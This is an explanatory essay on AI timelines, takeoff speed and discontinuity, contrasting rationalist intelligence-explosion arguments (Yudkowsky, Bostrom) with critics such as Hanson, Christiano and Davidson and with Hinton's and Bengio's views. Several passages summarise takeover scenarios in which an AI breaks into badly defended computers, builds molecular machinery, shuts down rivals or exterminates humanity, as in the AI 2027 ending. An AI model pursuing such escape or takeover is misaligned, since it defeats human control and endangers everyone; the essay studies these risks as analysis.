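# How fast independent researchers worried about AI expect it to advance, compared with the rationalist expectation of an intelligence explosion

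## Timelines, takeoff speed and discontinuity

Several of the scientists who built modern artificial intelligence think it could end in catastrophe. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies today's systems, told a conference in May 2023, just after leaving Google, that humanity's survival is under threat once "smart things can outsmart us". Fortune (2023) reported that he was also not sure the problem had a solution. Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton, and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, have given similar warnings, and many academics have signed public statements that say the same.

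Eliezer Yudkowsky and the rationalists, the community of writers around him, had argued for years that advanced AI could destroy humanity. Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, recalls their typical scenario, in which a small team builds a system that improves itself from unimpressive to vastly superhuman in days, weeks or perhaps months, and human extinction follows soon after.

People who agree that AI might be catastrophic can still disagree about when it will reach human level, how fast it will improve from there, and whether the change will come as a jump. People arguing about AI risk often treat these three questions as one.

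### When, and how fast after that

A timeline is the time until AI reaches a stated level, usually human level at most cognitive work. Many writers call AI at about that level artificial general intelligence (AGI). Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it, and takeoff speed is how quickly this happens. Estimates of the period's length run from days to decades.

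The two clocks measure different stretches of time, so a short reading on one implies nothing by itself about the other. *Planning for AGI and beyond*, a 2023 statement from OpenAI under its chief executive Sam Altman, set them out as a two-by-two matrix. Many people at the company thought short timelines with a slow takeoff the safest combination, on the ground that short timelines make coordination easier and a slow takeoff likelier. With invented dates, the four combinations look like this:

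| | Gradual takeoff (years to decades) | Sudden takeoff (days to months) |
|---|---|---|
| **Short timeline** (about ten years or less) | AI matches people at most office work by 2032, then needs another twenty years to move far beyond them. | An AI company hands its research over to its own systems in 2029, and by the end of that year they outperform every human expert. |
| **Long timeline** (several decades) | Human-level AI arrives around 2060 after decades of piecemeal work, and a generation grows up alongside it as it improves. | Progress stalls until a small team finds the missing idea in 2055, and within weeks its system far exceeds human ability. |

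The top-left cell leaves little time to prepare but plenty of time to learn from working systems and correct mistakes. The bottom-right cell leaves decades to prepare but almost no warning at the end. Some forecasts don't fit in one cell. Byrnes expects a sharp takeoff but puts AGI "probably 5–25 years" away, which covers both rows. OpenAI preferred a gradual transition but expected even one that started slowly to go fairly quickly in its final stages.

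### Acceleration without a jump

A discontinuity is a jump in capability far above what the earlier trend predicted. The research group AI Impacts measures its size as the number of years the earlier trend would have taken to produce the same gain. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* gives the example of computer chess, where ratings jumped in 2007 by a bit over five years' worth of earlier progress. Such jumps matter to the argument about risk because they could give one party a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to overpower everyone else.

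The mathematician I. J. Good introduced the idea of an intelligence explosion in 1965, reasoning that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. The process behind it is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do that research better. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses "recursive self-improvement" for everything from a little AI help with human research to full automation, including cases where the gains soon fizzle out. By that definition, it has already begun. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, set a higher bar for an explosion, which they define as a dramatic AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. They judge that productivity gains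 have not yet reached the threshold for one. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, call any line between fast and explosive progress fairly arbitrary and decline to draw one.

An explosion in this sense can be smooth, with no single month in which progress jumps. Chan and colleagues work through a case in which AI systems do all AI research and nothing else holds them back. The first doubling of software quality takes 4.5 months, about as long as better software now takes to double training efficiency. Each later doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before: 3.4 months for the second, 2.6 for the third, and about two weeks by the ninth. The nine doublings take about 17 months in total, compared with 40 at a constant pace. By then, progress is running at ten times today's rate.

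The 76% figure is uncertain because it averages estimates with wide error ranges and leaves out shortages of computing power and data. Progress accelerates if the returns to research effort, written *r*, are above 1 and fades if they are below 1. This value measures whether AI-driven research outpaces the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Whatever the true number is, a fast feedback loop is still different from a discontinuity. AI Impacts doubts that such a loop is likely, but agrees that it would not strictly be a discontinuity, since each step would be only a little faster than the last. The group adds that it could feel much like one to people living through it.

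Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares a gradual AI takeoff to the face of Mount Everest, which is gradual and continuous, but which you still would not want to ski down. The post discusses an earlier model by Tom Davidson, in which AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them, with significantly superhuman systems within another year. People had been calling forecasts of that kind "slow takeoff". Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who popularised the term, meant a smooth takeoff, but he also expected longer timelines, so readers thought "slow" referred to calendar time. The post *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* argues that a smooth path may well be quicker in calendar time, because useful intermediate systems can speed up the work on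 their successors. That cannot happen if nothing useful exists until the final breakthrough.

Delays in the feedback loops also limit how abrupt self-driven growth can be. Davidson and colleagues distinguish three loops. When AI improves AI software, a new leading model takes about three months to train, though improvements made after training take much less time. When AI designs better chips, factories need many months to adopt the designs and produce enough of them. When AI builds more chip factories, the delay is years. Davidson and colleagues conclude that an extremely sudden transition is unlikely, and that the software loop has the most potential for suddenness. Ord argues mathematically that growth can outpace every exponential curve without ever turning vertical, and that vertical growth would require the time for each trip round the loop to shrink rapidly towards zero. If training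 always took three months, there would be four generations of AI a year, however large the improvement from one to the next.

If each generation of models improves on the last by a larger amount, the gaps between released models also grow, so an acceleration that looks smooth to a company's researchers could reach everyone else in large steps. Ord worries that society would then lose the chance to learn from the ill effects of intermediate systems.

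### A jump without self-improvement

Technology can also jump suddenly without helping to improve itself, which is easiest to see outside AI. Between the year 800 and the 1930s, explosives became a little over three times as powerful for their weight. A decade later, the first nuclear weapons were about nine thousand times as powerful for their weight as medieval explosives. AI Impacts' *The Biggest Technological Leaps* counts this as roughly 6,000 years of progress in one step. The jump came from a new physical principle, not from bombs helping to design better bombs. Large jumps are rare, but AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last updated in 2020) found ten that were each worth more than a century of earlier progress on at least one measure.

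*Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, a post from a project that maps the disagreements about AI risk, describes two ways research could produce a sudden jump in AI ability. In one, only a few breakthroughs of similar size remain, so the last covers a large share of the distance to human level. In the other, the final piece is like a missing gear in a machine that does little without it. The post gives whole brain emulation, the copying of a human brain into software, as a likely example, since 99% of the work would presumably yield far less than 99% of the ability. Hardware could also produce a jump. If plenty of powerful computers are already available when the first human-level system appears, its owners could immediately copy it or speed it up.

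Byrnes holds a strong version of the first view. He thinks that large language models, the technology behind current chatbots, will never reach superhuman general ability, and that someone will eventually find a different, simpler learning method closer to the brain's. He guesses that once that method first looks impressive, reaching superintelligence would take 0 to 30 person-years of research, and he expects an extremely sharp takeoff "even without recursive self-improvement". His main evidence is that the human brain uses a powerful general learning method that nobody yet knows how to build.

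The brain is evidence that such a method is possible, but much weaker evidence about whether it would be discovered all at once. AI Impacts finds the argument weak because many simple, valuable ideas have entered technology without a large jump, and Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare where there is a lot of money to be made. AI Impacts also raises the possibility that deep learning, the current approach, is already the simple method. The remaining progress would then come mostly from adding hardware, which is traditionally a reason to expect continuous progress.

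So an intelligence explosion and a jump can occur together, separately or not at all. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* sorts the best-known positions by which of the two they predict. Yudkowsky expects both an intelligence explosion and a jump that does not depend on one. Christiano expects the explosion without the jump. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, expects neither, but according to the post, he still thinks the world economy could double every few weeks or months after human-level AI arrives, compared with every couple of decades now.

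### Who is being compared

The outside researchers are scientists worried about AI catastrophe who made their careers and reputations outside the rationalist and effective-altruist communities. Hinton, Bengio and Russell meet this definition by their biographies alone. The rationalists are the community around Yudkowsky, the discussion site LessWrong and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley. Yudkowsky was a research fellow at MIRI when it published Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. Effective altruism is a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good, and it overlaps heavily with the rationalists in people and funding.

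The two groups are not cleanly separate. Bengio told the newsletter Obsolete that reading more about the subject made him more concerned, and rationalists and effective altruists had done much to build that literature. Funding also links the groups. The Logic's *Doom Inc* describes the warnings about extinction as part of a coordinated and well-funded movement, and notes that the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety, which organised the best-known open letters of 2023, share a major donor, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. The shared donor is a fair reason not to count each signature as an independent conclusion, though it is poor evidence about why any particular researcher changed his mind.

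By September 2026 the independent researchers had become even harder to separate from the rationalists. The paper by Chan and colleagues lists Hinton and Bengio as authors alongside Davidson of Forethought, a research organisation with roots in effective altruism, and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. Hinton's and Bengio's own statements from 2023 are therefore better evidence of what each believed individually than a joint text from 2026.

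The rationalists disagree among themselves too. Yudkowsky and Christiano debated takeoff in 2021. Even Christiano, the leading gradualist, gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. Byrnes estimated in 2025 that more than 95% of people working on AI alignment, safety and governance saw language models as on a smooth path to superintelligence, so an outside researcher can reject Yudkowsky's scenario and still agree with most of that field.

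The convergence claim is that outside researchers reached the rationalists' conclusions independently, and that this is evidence for those conclusions. Such evidence would support only the conclusions the two groups share. Bengio's basic case, in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, is that humanity is racing towards machines that are smarter than people and pursue their own goals, and nobody has a reliable way to make those goals compatible with ours. The danger is loss of control, meaning AI systems that act against human interests in ways people can no longer correct. That case includes no claim about whether takeoff would last a week or twenty years. Someone can therefore accept it, and agree with the rationalists that such machines are hard to control, without taking a position on an intelligence explosion.

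If outside researchers were alarmed because they expected an intelligence explosion, they would agree with more of Yudkowsky's picture, but their agreement could be weaker independent support for it. They and the rationalists might simply have accepted Good's argument, and both would be wrong if it failed. In May 2023 Hinton gave a different reason for his alarm, which was that he had changed his mind about how well the systems he had spent his life studying could already reason. That bears directly on how soon they might match people, but only loosely on how fast they would improve afterwards.

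## The rationalist case for a rapid intelligence explosion, and its critics within the movement

The argument for an intelligence explosion came from Irving John Good, an academic statistician, decades before the rationalist movement existed. Good had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs and was among the first advocates of Bayesian statistics, which treats beliefs as probabilities to be updated on evidence. He gave talks on thinking machines in 1962 and 1963 and wrote them up over the following year, according to his own note, reproduced in the blog post *Good 1964*. He wanted the explosion to happen, and he opened *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good 1966, though most writers date it to 1965) with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

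Good wrote that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once a machine could design machines better than people can. His argument, which Gizmodo calls a simple and elegant proof, is missing a premise, because a machine that can design a better machine might design one that is only slightly better. If the first improvement is worth 10 points, the next 5, the next 2.5 and so on, the improvements will continue forever but their total will never pass 20. For an explosion, each gain in intelligence must produce a comparable gain in the next design. The philosopher David Chalmers named this premise the proportionality thesis, and most of the later dispute is about whether it is true.

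### Yudkowsky's case

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) illustrated the question of how fast an intelligence explosion would proceed with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, so the reaction doubled every two minutes, and the team shut it down after 28 minutes. It grew that slowly only because a few of the neutrons came late, from the decay of fission products. If the immediate neutrons alone had produced the same ratio, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. The speed of growth therefore depends on both the size of the return and the delay before it can be reinvested.

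Yudkowsky used *k*, the physicists' symbol for the neutron ratio, for the return on reinvested thinking. If *k* is below 1, self-improvement fizzles, and millions of artificial geniuses achieve little more than one. If it is slightly above 1, AI gradually speeds up the world economy, a view he attributed to Hanson. His own expectation was a *k* far above 1 with almost no delay, because an AI could rewrite its software or rent more computers without waiting for anyone to build a chip factory. (A constant *k* above 1 produces steady doubling, which corresponds to an *r* of exactly 1, so the two thresholds are not the same.)

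He had three main reasons. The most abstract is about feedback. Evolution improved human brains, and human brains improved technology, but technology has not yet rebuilt the brains that produce it. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Hard Takeoff*, a post from his debate with Hanson, compared this with an investor who spends the interest on a bond. Wealth then grows in a straight line:

*y* = *mt*

If the investor reinvests the interest, growth depends on the wealth already there, and the line becomes an exponential curve:

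d*y*/d*t* = *my*, so *y* = e^(*mt*)

An AI that improves its own ability to improve itself changes the curve of technological progress in the same way. Yudkowsky concluded that such a system should either peter out or explode, and that a gradual "soft takeoff" would require a suspiciously well-tuned law of diminishing returns.

The equation doesn't support that conclusion by itself. As a reader pointed out under the post, *m* can take any value, and no value marks a boundary between slow and fast. Yudkowsky had told another commenter that the keyhole was the human timescale, because people could keep up with very few of the speeds at which an AI might improve. His argument assumes that the AI's speed is independent of ours, which the commenter disputed. People would do all the work of improving AI for years before it could take over, and afterwards it would still depend on the human economy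 for parts. Growth would then start at a human pace, whatever pace it reached later.

Yudkowsky's second reason comes from human evolution. If intelligence became much harder to improve as it increased, its evolution should have slowed down on the way to humans, but Yudkowsky saw no sign that it did. The step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus* took longer than the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens*, although he admitted that nobody can measure exactly how much intelligence each step added. Evolution is also very inefficient. In a population of half a million, a gene that raises fitness by 3% has about a 6% chance of spreading through the population, and takes about 875 generations to do so. Yudkowsky argued that if evolution could turn an ape's brain into a human one without foresight and without stalling, engineers who can plan ahead should improve intelligence more easily,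 and an AI that uses every gain to improve itself further should do it faster still.

The fossil record is evidence against a barrier to greater intelligence between apes and people. It is much weaker evidence about intelligence above the human level, which no species has reached, so Yudkowsky relied there on other evidence, such as people's poor mental arithmetic and the many reasoning errors psychologists have found. He also granted that selection for intelligence may have grown stronger over time, in which case the steady progress in the fossil record could have come from merely constant returns.

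His third reason was that an AI could quickly gain much more computing power. Our ancestors' brains grew about fivefold in five million years, but an AI might spread to five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes by renting it or breaking into badly defended computers. Salamon (2011), writing for the institute that later became MIRI, added that software can be copied, so the number of AIs could grow until one more copy would earn less than it cost to run. Yudkowsky also thought civilisation was a weaker competitor than it looks. Seven billion brains perform something like 10^26 operations per second on a naive count, but most people are not scientists, and scientists sleep, spend decades in education, repeat each other's work and communicate by talking. One well-funded project might therefore be able to buy as much computing power as people actually apply to a given research problem.

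The way AI has developed has weakened this argument. In 2008 Yudkowsky pictured a clever program running on modest hardware, with vast unused capacity available to it. Companies now train their leading systems on the largest clusters they can afford, so less idle hardware would be available after a breakthrough. The point about copying remains strong, because a cluster big enough to train a model can then run many copies of it.

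Together, the three reasons lead to the scenario called "hard takeoff" or "foom", in which a project run by a hedge fund, a university, Google or a government starts a chain of self-improvements that doesn't level off. Yudkowsky would not say whether reaching superintelligence would take "months or years, or days or seconds". As it nears that level, the AI learns to predict how proteins fold, orders custom proteins from laboratories by email and uses them to build molecular machinery. An AI that began seven days ahead of its nearest rival could by then be far enough ahead to shut the rival down.

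One milestone in that story has since been passed without a takeoff. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold became able to predict the structure of most single proteins with high accuracy. Yudkowsky had in mind an AI that would go on to design new molecular machines, which is much harder. Even so, he had placed structure prediction near the end of an intelligence explosion, and it appeared years early in a specialised program that can't do anything else.

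### Hanson's replies

Hanson accepted that machines would eventually do most of the world's thinking, but he objected to the idea that one small project could outrun everybody else. In *Two draft papers*, a mailing-list exchange from 2006, he observed that a person can share ideas inside his own head far more easily than with other people, yet most innovation comes from ideas that many people share. An isolated AI would therefore need an enormous advantage in internal communication to beat the world economy.

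In 2008 Hanson turned this into a thought experiment. A company called UberTool has a set of tools that are good for improving one another, and it plans to keep improving them in private until it can suddenly take over most industries. Hanson asked what it would take to convince someone to invest. The nearest real case he could find was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build better computer tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to an astonished audience in San Francisco, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson concluded that useful tools need thousands of small insights, which only a large community of builders and users accumulates. Yudkowsky thought the feedback had been too weak, since a better mouse does very little to improve the brain of the person designing the next one.

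Hanson also pointed to three events in history that had sharply raised the growth rate of the human population or economy: the arrival of humans, farming and industry. The advantage of going first had shrunk each time. Humans displaced their rivals almost completely. About half of the spread of early farming came from farmers taking over land, and the other half from neighbours copying them and intermarrying with them. The industrial revolution enriched northern Europe, but Edinburgh, which was involved from the start, did not conquer the world. Hanson attributed the trend to information leaking more easily, and he expected the trend to continue.

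Yudkowsky thought these comparisons missed the point because none of the three events after the first had changed the mind doing the inventing. He argued that the big changes in history came when something altered the process of improvement itself, as sex did for evolution, and writing and science did for culture. Hanson found that this fit the record poorly. Of the five most dramatic events in early fossil history, perhaps two were changes of that kind. Writing appeared at roughly the same time as farming, but few people could write, and what they wrote did not help farmers. Yudkowsky replied that Hanson was reading too much precision into a loose scheme. That is a fair defence, but a scheme that loose can do little to predict how large the next change would be.

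Their underlying disagreement was about what makes a mind powerful. When they debated again in public in 2011, Yudkowsky guessed that AI needed about ten more deep insights to reach human-level intelligence. Hanson compared a mind to New York, which is powerful because so much has accumulated there. A better-planned city in the desert would attract nobody. By the same reasoning, an AI in a basement, however elegant its design, would start far behind people and stay there unless it could somehow inherit what they know.

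Events since then have partly supported both Hanson and Yudkowsky. Language models got most of their ability by absorbing a large part of what people have written, much as Hanson said a machine would have to, and several companies now release models of similar strength within months of one another. But the learning method is simple and very general, and needed few new ideas to work, which is closer to Yudkowsky's guess. Yudkowsky later acknowledged that deep learning had scaled and generalised faster and earlier than the view he had defended against Hanson suggested. He took this as a warning that reality can be more extreme than his forecasts. It is also evidence that AI can become very capable without rewriting itself, contrary to what he argued in 2008.

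In 2011 Hanson described the scenario as "a small chance that's worth looking into" and said he was glad that somebody was working on it. He still doubted it in his 2016 book *The Age of Em*. *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) quotes the book's description of a small team with tiny resources and one big innovation in software design.

### Bostrom and the single winner

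Nick Bostrom, then a philosopher at Oxford, brought the argument to a much wider audience with his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He reduced it to one formula:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort going into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, lists Bostrom's reasons for expecting a high ratio of optimisation power to recalcitrance. Near human level, recalcitrance could be low, since a project can buy more hardware and a smart AI could quickly read the whole internet. Optimisation power would rise at the same time because success attracts investment, and it would rise faster once the AI passed a crossover point and was doing most of the work of improving itself.

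Bostrom's formula shows why the crossover matters. While people do the work at a constant rate and the difficulty stays the same, intelligence grows linearly. After the crossover, effort grows with intelligence, so growth becomes exponential. If improvement also gets easier as the system gets smarter, growth is faster than exponential. But if difficulty rises in proportion to intelligence, growth is linear again, even if the AI does all the work. The formula doesn't settle which case is right, because that depends on recalcitrance, Bostrom's term for this difficulty, which nobody had measured by 2014.

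Bostrom called a takeoff slow if it lasted decades or centuries, moderate if it lasted months or years, and fast if it lasted minutes, hours or days. He thought a slow one less likely than the other two. He argued that the speed of takeoff affects whether one project can dominate. Rival technology projects are usually some months or a few years apart; the Soviet Union, for example, tested its first atomic bomb four years after the United States. If takeoff is shorter than the gap between first and second place, the leading project completes its takeoff before any other begins. It may then hold a decisive strategic advantage, which it could use to become what Bostrom called a singleton, a single authority with no effective opposition. If takeoff lasts decades, followers have time to copy the leader, and a world of many competing powers is more likely.

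Suddenness mattered to this argument for three reasons. First, a system could go from unimpressive to unstoppable before governments or the public had noticed anything worth reacting to. Second, engineers normally make a technology safe by watching it fail on a small scale and correcting it, but here the first serious failure would come from a system already too strong to correct, so someone had to solve the problem of controlling it in advance and largely in theory. Third, a sudden explosion would produce one winner, so the future would depend on the goals of a single machine, with no rival to check it if those goals were slightly wrong.

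Yudkowsky argued in 2013 that a hard takeoff was neither necessarily bad nor inevitably good, because the outcome depended entirely on the AI's goals. He also described the opposite extreme, a gradual takeoff in which many AIs trade discoveries and none gets far ahead. People would still fall behind, because human brains cannot download those discoveries, much like a poor country whose laws keep out foreign investment.

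### Christiano's test

The most influential dissent came from Paul Christiano, who was part of the movement. He took the risk of losing control of AI as seriously as Yudkowsky did and spent his career on it, but he thought the prediction of a sudden takeoff was wrong. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), he replaced the vague words "slow" and "fast" with a testable prediction that there would be a complete four-year period in which world output doubles before the first one-year period in which it doubles.

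World output now takes more than twenty years to double. Doubling in four years would require growth of about 19% a year, roughly twice China's average over the three decades after 1978. Christiano expects the world to go through such a stage, with AI transforming everything, before growth gets even faster. Yudkowsky thinks growth could look fairly ordinary until very near the intelligence explosion. The word "slow" was not meant to be very reassuring, since even a slow takeoff goes from a four-year doubling to a one-year doubling, perhaps with only a few years in between.

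Christiano mainly argued that before anyone builds an AI that is excellent at improving AI, somebody will build one that is mediocre at it. Because even a mediocre one is worth a great deal of money, companies will use it and improve it step by step. By the time an excellent version exists, the world will already be changing quickly. His argument is similar to the commenter's reply to *Hard Takeoff*, but adds competition as the reason the gaps would fill up.

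He also responded to the argument from evolution. Humans did pull ahead of chimpanzees abruptly, he argued, but evolution selected for reproduction rather than skill with technology, so when brains happened to cross a useful threshold, a lot of easy progress was still untapped. AI companies are trying to make their systems useful at every stage, so they should pick up the easy gains as they go. This depends on how good the companies are at noticing those gains. If researchers overlook something important for years, as Yudkowsky thinks they regularly do, AI ability could jump for the same reason that human ability did.

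In late 2021 Yudkowsky and Christiano argued about this at length in online conversations that MIRI published. Yudkowsky did not accept economic output as the measure, because he expected regulation and inertia to keep AI out of large parts of the economy, so that a system could become dangerous before it affected the growth figures. He also distrusted smooth trends in general, because people tend to choose the smooth graph after the event. Christiano pressed him for predictions that would separate their views before the world ended. They had trouble finding any, because a gradualist expects steady progress until things get very fast, and someone who expects a late jump also expects fairly ordinary progress until then.

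They did find one question with a deadline: whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, by 2025. Christiano put the chance at about 8% and Yudkowsky at 16% or more. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-medal scores. The result favours Yudkowsky, but only by about two to one, the ratio of their estimates, and both men had thought it unlikely. It is also better evidence of how fast AI is progressing than of whether that progress is gradual or sudden. Both systems solved five of the six problems and failed on the hardest, which looks more like fast improvement than a sudden leap past human mathematicians.

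### Davidson's model

Christiano had given an argument and a test, but had not calculated how long takeoff should last. Tom Davidson, then at Open Philanthropy, did so in his 2023 report *What a compute-centric framework says about takeoff speeds*. Astral Codex Ten had summarized Hanson's 2008 position as gradual progress, with each technology providing the starting point for the next. Davidson's model keeps this gradual progress and adds the feedback that Yudkowsky had stressed.

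The model starts from "effective compute", the computing power used to train an AI multiplied by improvements in software efficiency. More effective compute lets AI do a larger share of people's work tasks. Those tasks include designing chips and writing better training software, so each increase in automation speeds up the growth of effective compute. Spending also rises as investors see what AI can earn, and all of these changes are continuous in the model.

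The length of takeoff then depends mainly on how much more effective compute is needed and how fast it grows. Davidson's best guess was that AI able to do all cognitive tasks would need about ten thousand times as much effective compute as AI able to do 20% of them. That increase would have taken a very long time at the pace of earlier decades, but with more spending and increasing automation, his central estimate was about three years. He gave takeoff roughly a 10% chance of taking less than three months, a 25% chance of taking less than a year, and an 80% chance of taking less than ten years.

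These numbers depend heavily on the assumed distance between AI that can do a fifth of all work and AI that can do all of it. The range is wide because there was hardly any direct evidence for that distance. If it turns out to be very short, takeoff shrinks to months, even with the same mechanism. Still, the model made it harder to assume that a smooth takeoff would be leisurely. Davidson started from Christiano's assumptions, with no missing insight and no secret project, and got a takeoff in the middle of Bostrom's moderate category.

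### AI 2027 and its revisions

By 2025 the movement's best-known scenario resembled Davidson's model much more than a brain in a basement. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published *AI 2027* in April 2025 with Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean. The scenario goes month by month. In March 2027 a fictional company called OpenBrain has AI that programs better than its best engineers. The company sets large numbers of copies to work on AI research, and by September they are making about a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. Superintelligence arrives by the end of the year. In one ending the AI exterminates humanity in 2030, and in the other the company slows down in time to make its systems safe.

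Takeoff in this story lasts about nine months, far longer than the hours or days of the early rationalist picture and much shorter than Davidson's central estimate. Each step speeds up the next, and no single discovery causes the takeoff. OpenBrain always has a competitor, a Chinese rival that is a few months behind and steals its model. Yet two of the three effects of a sudden takeoff remain. The public learns very little about what happens inside the company, and its researchers have only weeks to test each generation before the next replaces it. A continuous acceleration that is fast enough and mostly secret can affect outsiders in nearly all the ways a sudden jump would.

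AI 2027 presented 2027 as a plausible year, not a firm prediction, and Kokotajlo's own median had already moved to 2028 by the time the scenario appeared. By November 2025 he was speaking of about 2030. At the end of December the group published a new model, and the Guardian reported that the group now expected AI to take over coding in the early 2030s and superintelligence to arrive around 2034. The group had found that automating only part of the research speeds it up less than they had assumed. In April 2026 they moved their dates earlier.

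Within a single year, the forecasters who had thought hardest about the question moved their timelines by several years, first one way and then the other. The length of takeoff they expected also changed, from nine months in the scenario to closer to a few years, going by a simple comparison of dates in the December forecast. Throughout the year, they still expected AI to drive takeoff by taking over AI research and then accelerating it.

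Not everyone in the movement accepts this view. Yudkowsky restated his case in September 2025 in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, written with Nate Soares of MIRI, and Byrnes still expects a new kind of AI to arrive abruptly. But if Byrnes is right that almost everyone else in the field sees a smooth path from language models to superintelligence, most of them now hold a version of the intelligence explosion closer to Christiano's than to the one Yudkowsky defended against Hanson.

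## Hinton and Bengio on how fast AI will pass human ability

Hinton's and Bengio's views on speed are scattered through interviews, lectures, blog posts and a few papers, and neither has published anything like Davidson's model or the month-by-month story in *AI 2027*. Interviewers usually asked them when AI would pass human ability and seldom what would happen next, so there is much more evidence about their timelines than about the takeoff they expect.

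### Hinton's change of mind in 2023

In March 2023, while still at Google, Hinton told CBS that he had until recently expected general-purpose AI in 20 to 50 years, but now thought it might take 20 years or less. *A brief collection of Hinton's recent comments on AGI risk*, a post on LessWrong, reproduces the exchange. Asked whether five years was a silly guess, he said he would not completely rule it out, though a few years earlier he would have said "no way". The interviewer also asked whether it worried him that AI could take off very quickly and catch people unprepared. "It does a bit," he said, but he then talked about when AI would arrive rather than how quickly it would take off.

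By May his estimates were shorter. In KUNC's *The godfather of AI warns of AI possibly outperforming humans* (2023), a public-radio transcript, he says machines with more general intelligence than a person are "maybe only five years away", though he had long thought they were 30 to 50 years off. On 3 May he wrote on Twitter that he predicted 5 to 20 years, "but without much confidence". That post is the best guide to what he believed that spring, because he wrote it himself and gave a range rather than only its low end.

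The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter about AI, complained at the time that readers noticed how afraid Hinton was and how many experts agreed with him, but not how confident he was. Hinton's numbers do look like rough impressions. He even gave his old estimate as 20 to 50 years in one interview and 30 to 50 in another.

A comparison between the brain and GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, changed Hinton's mind. "I have suddenly switched my views," he told MIT Technology Review, in an interview that Fortune (2023) also covered. For years he had assumed that artificial neural networks were a poor imitation of biological ones, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *The ‘Godfather of A.I.’ Now Warns of Its Dangers*. A human brain has about 100 trillion connections, while the models behind ChatGPT had between half a trillion and a trillion. Yet Hinton thought GPT-4 knew "hundreds of times more" than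 any one person (Fortune, 2023). If so, it stored at least ten thousand times as much knowledge per connection as a brain does, and he suggested that it might have a much better learning algorithm.

The comparison is weaker than it sounds because GPT-4 was trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, so its knowledge reflects the amount of text as well as how well it learned. People have generally needed far fewer examples than neural networks to learn the same thing. Hinton answered that a trained model such as GPT-4 could learn a new task very quickly. That is true, but it is a different kind of learning from the training that gave the model its knowledge, and the difference matters for his main argument.

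### Why digital copies could learn more than people

Hinton's main argument is about how knowledge moves from one mind to another. A neural network stores what it has learned in the strengths of its connections, called weights, and learns by changing them. In WBUR's *The ‘Godfather of AI’ says we can’t afford to get it wrong* (2025), he described the basic problem as deciding whether to strengthen or weaken each connection.

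A digital computer follows its instructions exactly, so the same weights behave in the same way on any suitable machine. A company can therefore run many identical copies of a network and give each one different data. Each copy works out how its own data should change the weights. The copies then average their proposed changes, and all of them apply the result:

Δ*w* = (Δ*w*₁ + Δ*w*₂ + … + Δ*w*ₙ) ÷ *n*

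Here Δ*w*₁ is the change the first copy computes, and *n* is the number of copies. Afterwards the copies are still identical, but each has learned from all the data. If they average after every small step, they reach the same result as a single network trained on all the data, but much sooner.

Suppose a thousand copies of an AI model each study a different week of hospital cases. At 40 hours a week, that makes 40,000 hours, or about twenty years of full-time work. In principle, every copy finishes the week having learned from all of it.

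Brains can't do this because no two are wired alike. Copying the strength of a connection from one person's brain to another's would be useless, even if a surgeon could do it. People have to put what they know into words, and the listener has to work out what to change in his own brain to make sense of them. Linguists estimate that speech carries about 39 bits a second. At that rate, a trillion weights stored at 16 bits each would take about 13,000 years to read aloud. That overstates the gap, since most of those bits don't contain a new lesson, but the gap would still be enormous if only one bit in a million did.

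Hinton came to this argument while working at Google on computers that would work more like brains and use far less electricity. In a December 2022 paper he described "mortal computation", in which a network learns to exploit the quirks of the particular hardware it runs on. Such a machine could use little power, but its knowledge would be lost when its hardware failed, and it could not pass its weights to another machine. He came to think that digital computers had the advantage, despite all the electricity they use. Fortune (2024) reported that he made the same case when he won the Nobel Prize, and *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) refers to his idea of thousands of copies forming "hive minds".

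On this account, AI passes people because it has much more experience than any one person, which doesn't require recursive self-improvement. People write the learning rule, and the copies neither replace it nor change their own code.

This kind of growth need not accelerate either. Doubling the number of copies doubles the data they can process, but learning more does not in itself make a system better at learning, and Good's argument depends on that improvement. If useful data runs out, extra copies stop helping.

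Hanson argued in 2006 that an isolated AI would need an enormous advantage in internal communication to outpace the world economy. Hinton, who came to the subject from neural networks, describes such an advantage. But only an organisation with thousands of machines and a great deal of data could make much use of it, so it doesn't support Yudkowsky's scenario of a small project in a basement.

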